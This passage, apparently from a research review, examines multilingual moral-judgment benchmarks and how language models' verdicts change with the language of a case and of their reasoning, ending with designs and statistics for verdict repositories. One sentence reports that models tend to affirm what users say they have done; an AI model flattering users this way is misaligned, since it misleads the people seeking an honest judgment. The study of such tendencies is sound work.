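The judges were workers on Prolific, up to 113 per language. The researchers opened each study at a time of day that suited regions where people speak the language. Three people judged each of the 488 situations. In the longer of two studies, they also explained their choice, predicted its consequences, and rated which principles and factors had influenced them. All participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 and a Hofstede questionnaire about cultural values. Users of the dataset can therefore compare judges by their stated values as well as by language.

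This makes 1,464 judgments per language and 8,784 in total. The paper's main text gives a total of 5,256, apparently because it adds the longer study's 582 judgments to the shorter study's 294 situations instead of its 882 judgments. Few people made these judgments. Each participant judged 30 situations in the shorter study and seven in the longer one, so about 30 people supplied 60% of the judgments in each language.

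Three judges per situation are also too few to show reliably what most speakers of a language think. Suppose that 60% of Hindi speakers and 60% of Russian speakers would arrest the cousin. A majority of three randomly chosen judges will favour arrest 65% of the time, so the two languages will get opposite verdicts about 46% of the time, even though opinion is split the same way in both. UniMoral is better suited to comparing averages over many situations than to determining how speakers of one language would judge a single situation.

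### Adaptation

An adapter would move Kevin to a place the judges know. In a Chinese version he might become Wang Lei, an officer at a county police station, and the adapter would have to decide which kind of cousin the suspect is. Choosing an older cousin who grew up in the same house would make the conflict vivid but also strengthen his family's claim on him. If local rules require officers to give up cases that involve relatives, ignoring the rule would make the story implausible, while adding the option of passing the case to a colleague would remove most of the dilemma.

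Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, adapted cases on a larger scale because they thought direct translation, as in UniMoral, keeps too much of the original setting. A literal Korean or Hindi version of an American story may still take place at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant. Their benchmark, MCLASH, starts from 345 long English dilemmas about high-stakes situations. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, adapted them into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The researchers told it to replace names and change events that would be unlikely in the new culture, but to keep the details and the values at stake. They had also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, which mostly produced direct translations.

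Native speakers then corrected the situations using a checklist that included food, institutions, gestures and currency. Where a story mentioned Amazon, a Korean reviewer could substitute the technology companies Naver or Kakao. To check the results, Lee and colleagues translated each story back into English and looked for details that were still American. They report no score for agreement between reviewers, since several substitutions may be equally good.

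The team discarded cases that were irrelevant to a culture or that the model had adapted badly. This left 330 cases in Malay, 319 in Spanish, 317 in Korean, 277 in Hindi and 264 in Chinese, for a total of 1,852 including the English originals. The Chinese set therefore lacks nearly a quarter of the original cases. Dropping a story that makes no sense in China is reasonable, but it removes situations in which the two societies may differ most, so the remaining cases may make them look more alike than they are.

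Each situation in MCLASH comes with five descriptions of a character, whose priorities determine whether the stored answer is yes, no or ambiguous. In one case, firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 alder trees, and their chief thought they could all take some of the wood home. The state's ethics commission reprimanded him. The question is whether punishing him is acceptable to somebody who values ethical public service but also forgives honest mistakes, and the stored answer is "ambiguous". This tests whether a model can apply values that the text describes. MCLASH contains no verdicts from local judges, so it cannot show what people in Korea or Malaysia think of the chief.

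The moral question in the fire chief's case also depends partly on the institution involved. If an adapter replaced the ethics commission with an anti-corruption agency that brings criminal charges, "punishing" him would suggest prison instead of a reprimand. Local readers would then be judging a harsher act. A reviewer who checks only for cultural fit could miss the change, because every sentence might still sound natural.

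### Native writing

A native version of Kevin's case would start from a topic, such as a conflict between family and office, and leave the rest to local writers. A writer in China might describe a policeman whose uncle once paid his school fees. The uncle now asks him to drop a charge against his cousin, the uncle's son, who started a fight and is about to apply for a government job. This example is invented, and only members of the society could write a real native case. But it differs from Kevin's case in two important ways, because the cousin is guilty and the policeman owes the uncle a debt. So if Chinese judges refused the uncle's request and American judges wanted Kevin to hold off the arrest, nobody could conclude that Americans care more about family.

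*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) is closer to native writing than UniMoral or MCLASH, though an American model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, helped to write it. Its sources are summaries of 833 episodes of a Chinese television programme, *Observations on Morality*, and 229 examples of moral failings from newspapers and academic papers. GPT-3.5 turned each into three short scenes. Annotators then identified the people involved and a rule that each should follow, and the model helped to write possible actions and reasons for breaking the rules.

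Each item offers a right action, a wrong action, and one that continues the story without moral significance. The annotators used five principles, based partly on Confucian tradition, to determine the right answer: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. An act that violates any of them counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of a courier who sees someone drowning. Jumping in to help would break the rule of delivering food on time but none of the five principles, so it cannot serve as the wrong answer.

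This procedure gives every item one right answer, which fits poorly with cases where well-meaning people disagree. If obeying a parent would harm a stranger, for example, either choice may violate a principle. The stored verdicts also come from only 15 senior university students. A second annotator checked each entry, and disputed entries went to three expert reviewers. The most common fault, found in 13.7% of entries before correction, was a third option that had moral implications or was too similar to the others.

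After removing near-duplicates, the team had 7,597 templates. They turned each into four questions, covering the most and least appropriate actions for a participant and for a bystander. These 30,388 questions come from only about 3,200 original scenes, and no survey of the Chinese public supports their answers.

Li and colleagues rewrote some of these questions to match posts from r/AmItheAsshole, which changed the task from choosing what somebody should do to judging whether a narrator had acted wrongly. They derived the new verdicts from the old answer key, so no one had judged the rewritten stories. People can think a different action would have been best without condemning the narrator, so changing a case's format within one language can alter it as much as translating it can.

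### Testing whether two versions are the same case

The oldest check is back-translation. One person translates the text, another translates it back without seeing the original, and a third compares that version with the original. Costa and colleagues used it for the materials in their first experiment, and Kumar and Jurgens used it for the Hindi version of their questionnaires. In Kevin's case it would expose the missing action in the second option but not the choice of cousin, because *tángxiōng* and *biǎoxiōngdì* both translate back as "cousin". Back-translation detects lost content better than added content. When a case is meant to be adapted, a back-translation that matches the original perfectly may mean that nobody adapted anything.

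Programs can run similar checks on thousands of cases. Li and colleagues compared numerical representations of each original and its translation, and found average similarities of 0.71 for the Reddit posts and 0.79 for the Chinese cases. They also had language models score both versions for moral concerns such as care and loyalty, and the scores correlated at 0.83 or higher. Two bilingual people inspected a sample, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Google Translate. Some accurate translations received low similarity scores because they replaced an idiom or the name of an online platform. An inaccurate translation can also receive a high score, since deleting a single "not" can reverse a case's meaning while barely changing its score.

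Researchers can test whether translation changes verdicts by randomly assigning bilingual people one version of a case and comparing their answers. But the results can mislead if the participants are native speakers of only one of the languages, because people may judge a case differently in a foreign language. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, 19% of native Spanish speakers would push the man off the footbridge in the Spanish version and 47% in the English one, which on its own suggests a serious translation problem. Native English speakers showed the reverse pattern. Averaged over both groups, the share was 32.5% in English and 29.5% in Spanish, so the translation made little difference. A sound test therefore needs native speakers of both languages, and even then bilingual people may not resemble monolingual speakers.

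Statisticians can also test for measurement invariance, the comparability between groups that the original moral foundations questionnaire lacked. Suppose judges rate several cases about helping relatives. A simple model for the rating that judge *j* gives to case *i* is

*x(i, j) = a(i) + b(i) × t(j) + error*

Here *t(j)* is the judge's general loyalty to relatives, *a(i)* is the rating expected from a judge who scores zero on the loyalty scale, and *b(i)* is how strongly loyalty affects the rating. The cases are invariant if *a* and *b* are the same in every language. If the Chinese word for Kevin's cousin suggests a closer bond and raises *a* by half a point, Chinese judges will give higher ratings than equally loyal Americans. To test for invariance, a statistician fits the model with separate values of *a* and *b* for each language, then with shared values, and checks whether sharing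 them makes the fit clearly worse.

This test needs many judges who each rate several related cases, so three judges per situation are far too few. It also cannot show why a case fails. The cousin case might fail in Chinese because it was translated poorly or because Chinese people have a particular norm about arresting relatives. If every case has the same translation bias, the test may miss it, since the bias will look like a real difference in loyalty.

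Native controls address this problem by adding cases that local people wrote and judged. If a difference between languages appears in translated cases but not in native ones, translation is a likely cause. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses UniMoral as such a control for language models, but UniMoral's situations were translated from English with the same program used for the rest of the paper's material. UniMoral therefore controls for the origin of the verdicts but not of the situations, so it does not remove whatever advantage translation gives, contrary to what the paper argues.

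Li and colleagues' design is more informative, because they translated English cases into Chinese and Chinese cases into English. If translation made verdicts milder, the translated versions would receive milder verdicts in both sets, whereas if Chinese made verdicts milder, the Chinese versions would.

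## How language models judge the same case in different languages

Comparing verdicts across languages is easier with a language model than with people. Few people can judge a case in both Hindi and Russian, but a model can judge both versions in separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier verdict. If the verdicts differ, the difference may come from the translation, the norms that the model associates with each language, its skill in that language, or chance, but not from a change of judge.

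### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The widest comparison is MultiTP, from *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024). It tested 19 models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and is now mainly of historical interest. MultiTP turned the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas into short texts. Its 460 English vignettes vary six of the original nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Google Translate extended the set to 107 languages. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, each vignette has two versions with the options in opposite orders, for a total of 98,440 texts (460 × 107 × 2).

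For each language, Jin and colleagues summarised a model's choices as six shares, such as the share of age dilemmas in which it saved the younger group. They compared these with the same six shares for Moral Machine participants. The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

*M = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (h₆ − m₆)²]*

Here *h* is the human share for a factor and *m* is the model's share. A score of 0 means the shares are identical. The maximum is √6, or about 2.45, which occurs only when the people and the model are at opposite extremes on all six factors.

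Few models came close to human preferences. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on each factor if the gaps are equal. GPT-4o mini was furthest from human preferences because it took the same side almost every time. For example, it saved humans over animals in every case, while Moral Machine users did so about 79% of the time.

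A model therefore scores worse if it chooses more consistently than a human population does. Measured against the Moral Machine's worldwide shares, a model that always sided with the human majority would score about 0.80. A model that chose at random would score about 0.50, better than 16 of the 19 models. A low score shows that a model's choices split in roughly the same proportions as a population's, not that the model chooses what most people in that population would.

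Every model's preferences varied by language. Jin and colleagues report standard deviations across languages of 14.7 to 24.7, apparently in percentage points. They also sorted the languages into four groups by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. One group contains English, Finnish and Chinese, and another contains Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur. The model gave animals' lives more weight in a group that includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese than it did in other languages. Shared culture does not obviously explain these groupings.

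Jin and colleagues found that, for most models, the number of people who speak a language had almost no correlation with the misalignment score. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in Icelandic, compared with 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. This is encouraging but weak evidence that models are equally competent across languages. If a model understood nothing and always chose the first option, reversing the order of the options would bring all six of its shares to exactly 50%. It would then score about 0.50, which is better than Llama's 0.58 in English.

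The human baseline has problems beyond the Moral Machine's self-selected sample. The website offered only ten languages, so the people who represent Yoruba or Georgian speakers in MultiTP either read the dilemmas in another language or did not read them. Jin and colleagues matched languages with countries by weighting each country's languages by their number of speakers, but Spain and Mexico still share one Spanish text. Crowd workers checked the translations in 44 languages, fewer than half of the total. Finally, the models had to choose between two groups, as people did on the website, so the results cannot show in which languages a model would disregard age or gender if it had that option.

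### The Moral Machine's own translations

A smaller study avoided some of these problems by using only the website's ten languages and its own translations. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, generated 6,500 dilemmas with the Moral Machine's program and gave them to 12 models. They dropped five models that refused to answer or ignored the required format. Three of the remaining seven chose more or less at random.

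None of the seven models reproduced the human clusters of Western, Eastern and Southern countries. Spanish, the only language that Vida and colleagues assigned to the Southern cluster, never stood clearly apart from the Western languages. Some models' judgments varied by language in ways that people's do not. For instance, Llama 3 70B's preference for pedestrians who crossed legally was stronger in the Eastern languages than in the others, although the human clusters hardly differ in this preference.

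Vida and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B was the furthest of the seven models from human preferences. It tended to save pets over people and small groups over large ones. In MultiTP, the same model was among the three closest to human preferences. The results may differ because the tasks were worded differently. MultiTP asked whom the car should save, whereas Vida and colleagues asked the model to choose between two numbered outcomes that described who would be run over. If the model took its choice to mean the group to save, its answers would show the opposite of its real preferences. Whatever the cause, changing the test design affected the result more than most changes of language did.

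### Separating input language from reasoning language

Many newer models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so a single judgment can involve two languages. The *input language* is the language of the case, and the *reasoning language* is the language of the model's written reasoning. Most tests change both at once. Li and colleagues varied them separately, using their translated sets of Reddit posts and Chinese cases.

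The main example comes from Reddit. A wealthy couple's son has been dating a recovering addict for six months, and she is pregnant. The parents refuse to support her financially unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when everything was in English and supported them when everything was in Chinese. Mixing the languages showed which one made the difference.

| Input language | Reasoning language | Verdict on the parents |
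|---|---|---|
| English | English | Wrong |
| English | Chinese | Acceptable |
| Chinese | English | Wrong |
| Chinese | Chinese | Acceptable |

The model's verdict changed with the language it reasoned in. Its reasoning emphasised equality in English and loyalty in Chinese. A faulty Chinese translation cannot explain the change, because the model also supported the parents when it read the English original and reasoned in Chinese.

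To measure the two effects over a whole set of cases, let *Y(s, t)* be the percentage of narrators whom a model condemns when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *t*. With E for English and C for Chinese, the effects are

*input effect = ½ × (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|)*

*reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|)*

Each formula averages the sizes of the two differences found by changing one language and keeping the other fixed. Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the largest effect. On the Reddit posts, it condemned 54.9% of narrators when the story and reasoning were both in English, 33.7% with an English story and Chinese reasoning, 57.4% with a Chinese story and English reasoning, and 30.9% when both were in Chinese. Changing the story's language shifted the rate by 2.5 or 2.8 points, an input effect of about 2.7.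 Changing the reasoning language shifted it by 21.2 or 26.5 points, a reasoning effect of about 23.9. Both effects were under 3 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Nine of the 13 models in the study, most of them from 2025, completed all four conditions. Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 percentage points and an average input effect of 3.5 on the Reddit posts, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese cases. Applying the formulas to the condemnation rates printed for each model gives different averages, about 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit posts and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese cases. The reasoning effect is larger in both calculations, but the claim that it is about twice as large is less certain.

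### How many verdicts changed

The averages above measure changes in a model's overall rate of condemnation, so they miss changes that cancel out. If a model switches from "wrong" to "acceptable" in 50 cases and from "acceptable" to "wrong" in 50 others, its overall rate stays the same, although 100 narrators got a different verdict.

Individual verdicts show a different pattern from the overall rates. On the Reddit posts, changing only the story's language altered about 18% of verdicts on average over the nine models, and changing only the reasoning language altered about the same share. On the Chinese cases, changing the story's language altered 16% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language altered 13%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall rate on the Reddit posts barely moved, yet either change altered 13% of its verdicts.

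Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts in a consistent direction, while changing the story's language altered at least as many verdicts but in both directions. In a statistical model of all the verdicts, reasoning in Chinese made condemnation significantly less likely in both datasets, and presenting the story in Chinese had no significant effect. Changes that cancel out in the average still matter just as much to someone asking about a single dilemma.

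Some of the reasoning effect may come from the instruction itself. Li and colleagues told each model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who "thinks exclusively" in that language, which gave it a persona as well as a language. The models also did not always reason in the language they were told to use. When told to reason in English about the Chinese cases, Ernie never did, but it still condemned 43.6% of narrators, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its written reasoning cannot have caused this 12-point difference. Among the six models that reasoned in English more than 90% of the time when told to, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5.

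In a follow-up with 30 stories, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the ethical principles they would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, but the instruction seems to remove only part of the difference.

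### Leniency and moral priorities

Nearly all the models' verdicts were more lenient than the human verdicts in the two datasets. Reddit users condemned the narrator in 53.6% of the posts, while the models did so in 39.6% on average. For the Chinese cases, the human rate was 50% and the models' average was 29.7%. Only Ernie's rate exceeded the human one, and only on the Reddit posts. Most models became more lenient when both languages changed from English to Chinese.

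The comparison with humans is less informative than the comparison between languages, because Reddit's voters may be unusually harsh and the Chinese baseline is only a converted answer key. The narrator also asks in the first person whether he or she was wrong, and earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that models tend to affirm what users say they have done. A model with this tendency would find many narrators not at fault, whatever its moral standards.

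To find out whether the models' priorities changed, Li and colleagues had five of the 13 models rate how strongly each story involved seven moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. They then fitted an equation to each model's verdicts:

*log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b₇s₇*

*P* is the probability that the model condemns the narrator, each *s* is a story's rating on one concern, and each *b* is that concern's effect on the verdict. The constant *b₀* is the model's general harshness. Changing the reasoning language changed *b₀* considerably, but the order of the other coefficients stayed nearly the same (an average rank correlation of 0.88). In Chinese, the models mostly applied similar priorities more leniently. Across 42 countries, people's ranking of the trolley problems was similarly constant, but their level of approval varied.

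This result depends on the quality of the ratings. Two of the researchers checked them on only 20 stories, each in both languages, and agreement was weak for purity. Dividing authority into a family concern and an institutional one only slightly improved how well the equation tells condemned narrators from acquitted ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.764 to 0.768 in English and from 0.778 to 0.782 in Chinese. The distinction may still be useful for describing what a repository contains. GPT-OSS became more forgiving when a story involved family authority, whereas most of the other models became harsher.

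Switching languages sometimes changes a model's explanation in a more specific way than making it more lenient. In one Reddit post, a woman's sister and brother-in-law move in after medical debts cost them their home, and the woman objects when they shower together. A model that read the post and reasoned in English found her inconsiderate towards guests under severe stress. When both the post and the reasoning were in Chinese, the model supported her and added that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture", although nothing in the original post suggests that the family is Chinese. Li and colleagues chose this example because the verdict and the moral concerns had changed sharply, so it does not show how often models bring in a local norm.

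The experiment covers only English and Chinese, so the leniency could be specific to Chinese or appear in any language other than English. The models' reasoning in Chinese also contained about a quarter as many characters as their reasoning in English. Part of this gap arises because a Chinese character conveys more than a Latin letter, but the models may also have deliberated less in Chinese. Written reasoning also may not match the computation that produces a verdict. When Li and colleagues selected the pairs of English and Chinese answers with the most similar reasoning and explanations, 2.9% of the pairs still had different verdicts.

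### Agreement with local judges

A change of verdict could be desirable if it brought a model closer to the views of people who speak the language. Farid and colleagues tested this with 13 models that anyone can download, including small and medium-sized versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. As a control, they compared the models' choices with native speakers' verdicts from UniMoral in six languages. They measured agreement with the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and mistaken answers for each possible verdict.

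| Language | Agreement with that language's judges |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If the models had adapted equally well to each community, agreement would have been similar across languages. Part of the gap may come from the judges, because the majority view of only three people is an unreliable standard, especially where opinion is more divided. But this cannot explain the Hindi score of 0.32. With two equally common options, guessing would score about 0.5 and always giving the same answer about 0.33. The Hindi score suggests that the models often failed at the task, for instance by repeating one answer or giving answers that the scoring program could not use. A model that understood the Hindi text and applied American norms to it would probably have done better.

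On the Chinese cases from CMoralEval, the models' answers matched the answer key most closely when the cases were in Russian, with a score of 0.51. English, Chinese and Spanish followed closely. Presenting the cases in Chinese gave no advantage, even though Chinese annotators had written the answers. Farid and colleagues had used a translation program to produce the other five versions, which should, if anything, have favoured the original.

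They also tested whether the models' choices followed the values of the local judges, as measured by the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values was significantly associated with the choices, and care was not significantly associated with them in any language. UniMoral has few judges per language, so the test could have missed weak associations, but it does not support the idea that models follow local values.

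The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical theories in Qwen3.5-27B's explanations. The most common kind of reasoning was about consequences in five languages and about duty in Hindi. The researchers note that the emphasis on duty fits earlier findings about South Asia. However, the Hindi explanations were the shortest, and agreement with Hindi-speaking judges was the lowest. Qwen may simply have stated a rule in Hindi where it would have weighed consequences in another language.

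The training data for one model, OLMo 2, are public, so the researchers could search them for phrases that matched its answers. About 3% of the words in its English answers came from exact matches. Among matching documents with a web address, 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. Text in a user's language evidently influences how a model phrases an answer, but its verdict may still differ from local people's judgments.

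Farid and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nair, Gressel and Achuthan, which tested ten languages and also found that language significantly changed how models classified the same failures to help. None of the experiments in this section included the frontier models released in the second half of 2026, so the gaps may now be larger or smaller.

### Training a model to reason in the user's language

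Lee and colleagues tried to improve models' moral reasoning in several languages with a method called MET. They gave a model descriptions of 37 ethical ideas, such as care ethics and ways to handle moral uncertainty, written in the language of the case. The model selected the ideas relevant to the case, then used them to reason in that language. Another version, MET-D, added training on artificial dilemmas whose correct answers follow from a character's stated priorities. The model reasoned through these dilemmas, and the researchers trained it only on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

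The prompts alone were unreliable. Averaged over three test sets, they raised one small model's score by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the scores of two others by 0.5 and 3.5. With training, all three improved, by an average of 3.7 points on MCLASH and 4.2 on a translated set of cases about when breaking a rule is acceptable. The largest gain was 12.9 points, for one model in Malay.

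The MCLASH results help separate competence from culture, because the correct answers depend on the character's priorities, which the text states, and not on what local people think. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 64 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but 53 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Requiring this untrained model to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by 2.2 points. Respect for local norms cannot explain either gap.

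Lee and colleagues see cultural patterns in which ideas helped. For example, social-contract reasoning helped most in Korean and Chinese, which they connect with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But in their training experiment, language skill seems to have transferred more readily than culture. Training on Korean improved results in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi improved results in Korean by the same amount. The two languages share a word order. Korean and Chinese share a Confucian tradition, but training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean slightly lowered the Chinese score.

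The method's gains are modest, and the tests involved only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The trained model mentioned more of the ideas it had selected but did not always weigh them against each other. A higher score on MCLASH also does not show that MET-D would agree better with people in Seoul or Kuala Lumpur.

### Three explanations for a changed verdict

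When a model's answer condemns the parents in English and supports them in Chinese, the model may have adapted to local norms, interpreted one version less accurately, or given an unstable verdict that any rewording might have changed. More than one explanation can apply, but they predict different results in further tests.

| Test | Adaptation | Uneven competence | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
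| Compare with verdicts from local people | Model follows their differences | Agreement is lower in the weaker language | No consistent relation |
| Reword the case in the same language | Verdict mostly stays the same | Verdict may change more in the weaker language | Verdict changes about as often as between languages |
| Ask questions that the text itself answers | Correct in both languages | More mistakes in the weaker language | Mistakes do not depend on the language |
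| State that the family lives in another country | Verdict moves towards that country's norms | Little consistent change | Changes in no consistent direction |

Instability under rewording is the first explanation to rule out, because the others require a difference that survives rewording. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five phrasings of the same dilemmas in each of 14 languages. Two phrasings in the same language got the same answer only 81% of the time. The other 19% is about the same as the share of verdicts that changed when Li and colleagues changed one of the two languages. The models and cases differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Jin and colleagues' result shows that verdicts can change this often without any change of language. Li and colleagues ran each case once per condition, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and did not measure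 how often rewording a case in the same language would change the verdict.

A researcher who has several wordings in each language can subtract the instability. Let *d(E, C)* be the share of verdicts that differ between an English and a Chinese wording of the same case. Let *d(E, E)* and *d(C, C)* be the shares that differ between two wordings in the same language. The excess due to language is

*d(E, C) − ½ × [d(E, E) + d(C, C)]*

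Verdicts may differ more often between languages than they do, on average, between wordings in the same language. If the wordings are independent, this excess equals the average across cases of *(p − q)²*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that a random English or Chinese wording of a case leads to condemnation. Suppose that 20% of verdicts differ between the languages, 13% between English wordings and 15% between Chinese ones. The within-language average is 14%, so the excess is 6 percentage points. The square root of 0.06 is about 0.24, so the probability of condemnation typically differs by about 24 percentage points between the languages. If the excess is zero, changing the language matters no more than rewording the case. The wordings should come from separate translations, because a mistranslated word repeated in every Chinese version would look like an effect of the language.

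The evidence that models are less competent in some languages is stronger than the evidence that they adapt to the moral views of each language's speakers. Models scored lower in Korean, Hindi and Malay even when the text determined the answer, and they agreed with Hindi-speaking judges less often than guessing would. No model in the study by Vida and colleagues reproduced the human clusters. On the Chinese cases, the printed rates imply that the 13 models condemned about 33% of narrators in English and 29% in Chinese, so using Chinese took them further from the Chinese answer key. But that key is a poor substitute for public opinion, and the strongest models make far fewer language errors than the small ones in some of these tests. Adaptation remains possible for English and Chinese, which have abundant training text.

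Even when a model refers to local norms, as in the case of the shared shower, it may be repeating a stereotype or an official position that many citizens reject, rather than adapting to its users. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a website administrator deletes all controversial discussions about a public figure. A model called this censorship in English, but in Chinese it excused him, saying that social media management in China emphasises a "clean cyberspace". To find out whether that verdict is adapted to Chinese users, researchers would have to ask a broad sample of them what they think of the administrator.

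## Shared, local and layered repositories

Even if a repository's makers have collected verdicts from people in every society that uses their system, they still have to decide whose verdicts each user gets. A *shared repository* applies one set of cases and verdicts to everybody. A *local repository* holds one community's cases and verdicts, which the system uses only for members of that community. A *layered repository* combines a shared set of fixed verdicts with local verdicts on the remaining cases.

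### From a question to a verdict

Suppose the official with the nephew asks a chatbot whether she may hire him over a better-qualified stranger. The table shows what happens to her question under each design.

| Step | Shared | Local | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify her community | Not needed | Before the search | Only if no fixed verdict applies |
| Search for similar cases | Among all cases | Among her community's cases | Among fixed cases, then her community's |
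| Form the verdict | Majority of all judges | Majority of local judges | Fixed verdict, or else local majority |
| If no close local case exists | Use the nearest case from anywhere | Ask her for details, decline, or borrow a case | Use an estimate from all communities |

A shared repository is the easiest design to inspect, because two officials who ask the same question get the same answer wherever they live. But the most similar case may assume another country's rules, as with the American legal cases.

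Chen and Zhang's experiment resembles five small local repositories, because their program searched only the past decisions of the group in question. They also calculated how well an ideal judge, who always marked the right precedents, would perform. When the program retrieved only a few cases, even this judge sometimes failed, because none of them had the correct verdict. A community with few stored cases would probably have this problem more often. The program also had no minimum similarity, so it always returned something. Without such a minimum, a local repository might return an irrelevant case for the official's question, such as one about lending a nephew a car.

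If no case is similar enough, the system could borrow one from another community, but it is hard to know which community to choose. The Moral Machine put Brazil in a cluster with Poland and Russia, so neighbouring countries are not always the best source. Feng and colleagues propose adding questions without close precedents to the repository as new cases. This would help officials who later face a similar question, but the first official needs an answer before anyone has judged her case.

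*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives a reason for having two layers. Some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, require one answer for everybody, while others depend on the user's role, institution and culture. A layered repository might have a fixed verdict against selling public jobs and leave the hiring of relatives to local judges. Someone then has to decide how far each fixed verdict reaches, such as whether an official is selling a job if she gives it to a nephew whose father once paid her school fees. The system will behave almost like a shared repository if it applies its fixed verdicts broadly, and almost like a local one if it applies them narrowly.

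### What separate verdicts gain

In the earlier invented example, 70% of group A and 35% of group B accept an act, and the users are 30% A and 70% B. The best single verdict for these users is "unacceptable", and 45.5% of them disagree with it.

With separate verdicts, group A gets "acceptable", which 30% of its members reject, and group B gets "unacceptable", which 35% of its members reject. The share of users who disagree is

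0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 35% = 33.5%

All of the 12-point improvement comes from group A, where disagreement falls from 70% to 30%. Group B gets the same verdict as before. A third of users still disagree, because each group is divided internally.

Separate verdicts reduce disagreement only if the groups have opposite majorities, and only slightly if one of those majorities is narrow. If 55% of group A accepted the act instead of 70%, separate verdicts would reduce disagreement by only 3 points, from 41% to 38%. In the Moral Machine data, nearly every country leaned the same way on the six strongest preferences, so separate yes-or-no verdicts on those questions would have changed almost nothing.

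These figures assume that the system always identifies a user's group correctly. If a share *e* of each group receives the other group's verdict, disagreement in the original example becomes 33.5% + *e* × 33 percentage points. At an error rate of about 36%, the separate verdicts do no better than the single one. In the version where 55% of group A accept the act, an error rate of one in eight cancels the gain.

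### The cost of splitting the judges

Separate verdicts also require enough judges in each community. In another illustrative example, a repository has 200 judgments of a case from all communities together, and one community's true acceptance rate differs from the overall average by 10 percentage points (0.10). The variance of a single judgment is 0.24, as it is when 40% or 60% of people accept the act. The calculation assumes that the makers choose judges at random, that the judges answer independently and understand the case in the same way, and that the 200 judgments exclude those of the local judges.

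An estimate from *n* local judges has no systematic error but varies by chance. Its typical error is the square root of 0.24 ÷ *n*. For ten judges, this is about 0.155. The estimate from the whole pool varies much less but is off by the local gap. Its typical error is

√(0.10² + 0.24 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.106

The pool is therefore more accurate than ten local judges, even though it measures the wrong population. Local judges become more accurate once there are about 22 of them. It would take about 65 if the gap were only 0.05, and six if it were 0.20.

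A yes-or-no verdict depends on which side of one half an estimate falls, so replacing a shared pool with the same small number of local judges for each group can make verdicts more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Suppose the pool has 60 judges from group A and 140 from group B, in proportion to the users. Five judges from group A would produce its true majority verdict, "acceptable", about 84% of the time, while the pool would do so less than 10% of the time. Five judges from group B would produce its true majority verdict about 76% of the time, while the pool would do so about 90% of the time.

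The number of judgments grows quickly with the number of communities. With 50 communities, 100 cases and 22 judges per community for each case, a fully local design needs 110,000 judgments. If all communities have the same majority verdict on 80 of the cases, a layered design could settle each of these with 200 shared judgments and collect local ones only for the other 20, for a total of 38,000. But its makers would first have to identify those 80 cases, and if they used a small pilot study, chance differences between communities could easily mislead them.

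### Partial pooling

A repository need not choose between local judges and the pool. *Partial pooling* estimates a community's rate of acceptance from a weighted mix of its own judgments and everyone's:

*estimate = w × local average + (1 − w) × overall average*

*w = t ÷ (t + v/n)*

Here *t* is the variance between communities' true rates, *v* is the variance of a single judgment and *n* is the number of local judges. The local judges get more weight when communities differ more or when there are more local judges. With no local judges, the weight is zero and the estimate is the overall average. The formula assumes that the overall average is known and that communities' true rates roughly follow a bell curve around it.

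The table continues the illustration with *t* = 0.01, so communities typically differ from the average by 0.10. The last three columns show the typical error for a community that differs from the average by exactly that much.

| Local judges | Weight on local average | Local judges only | Pool only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.106 | 0.088 |
| 22 | 0.48 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.074 |
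| 100 | 0.81 | 0.049 | 0.106 | 0.045 |

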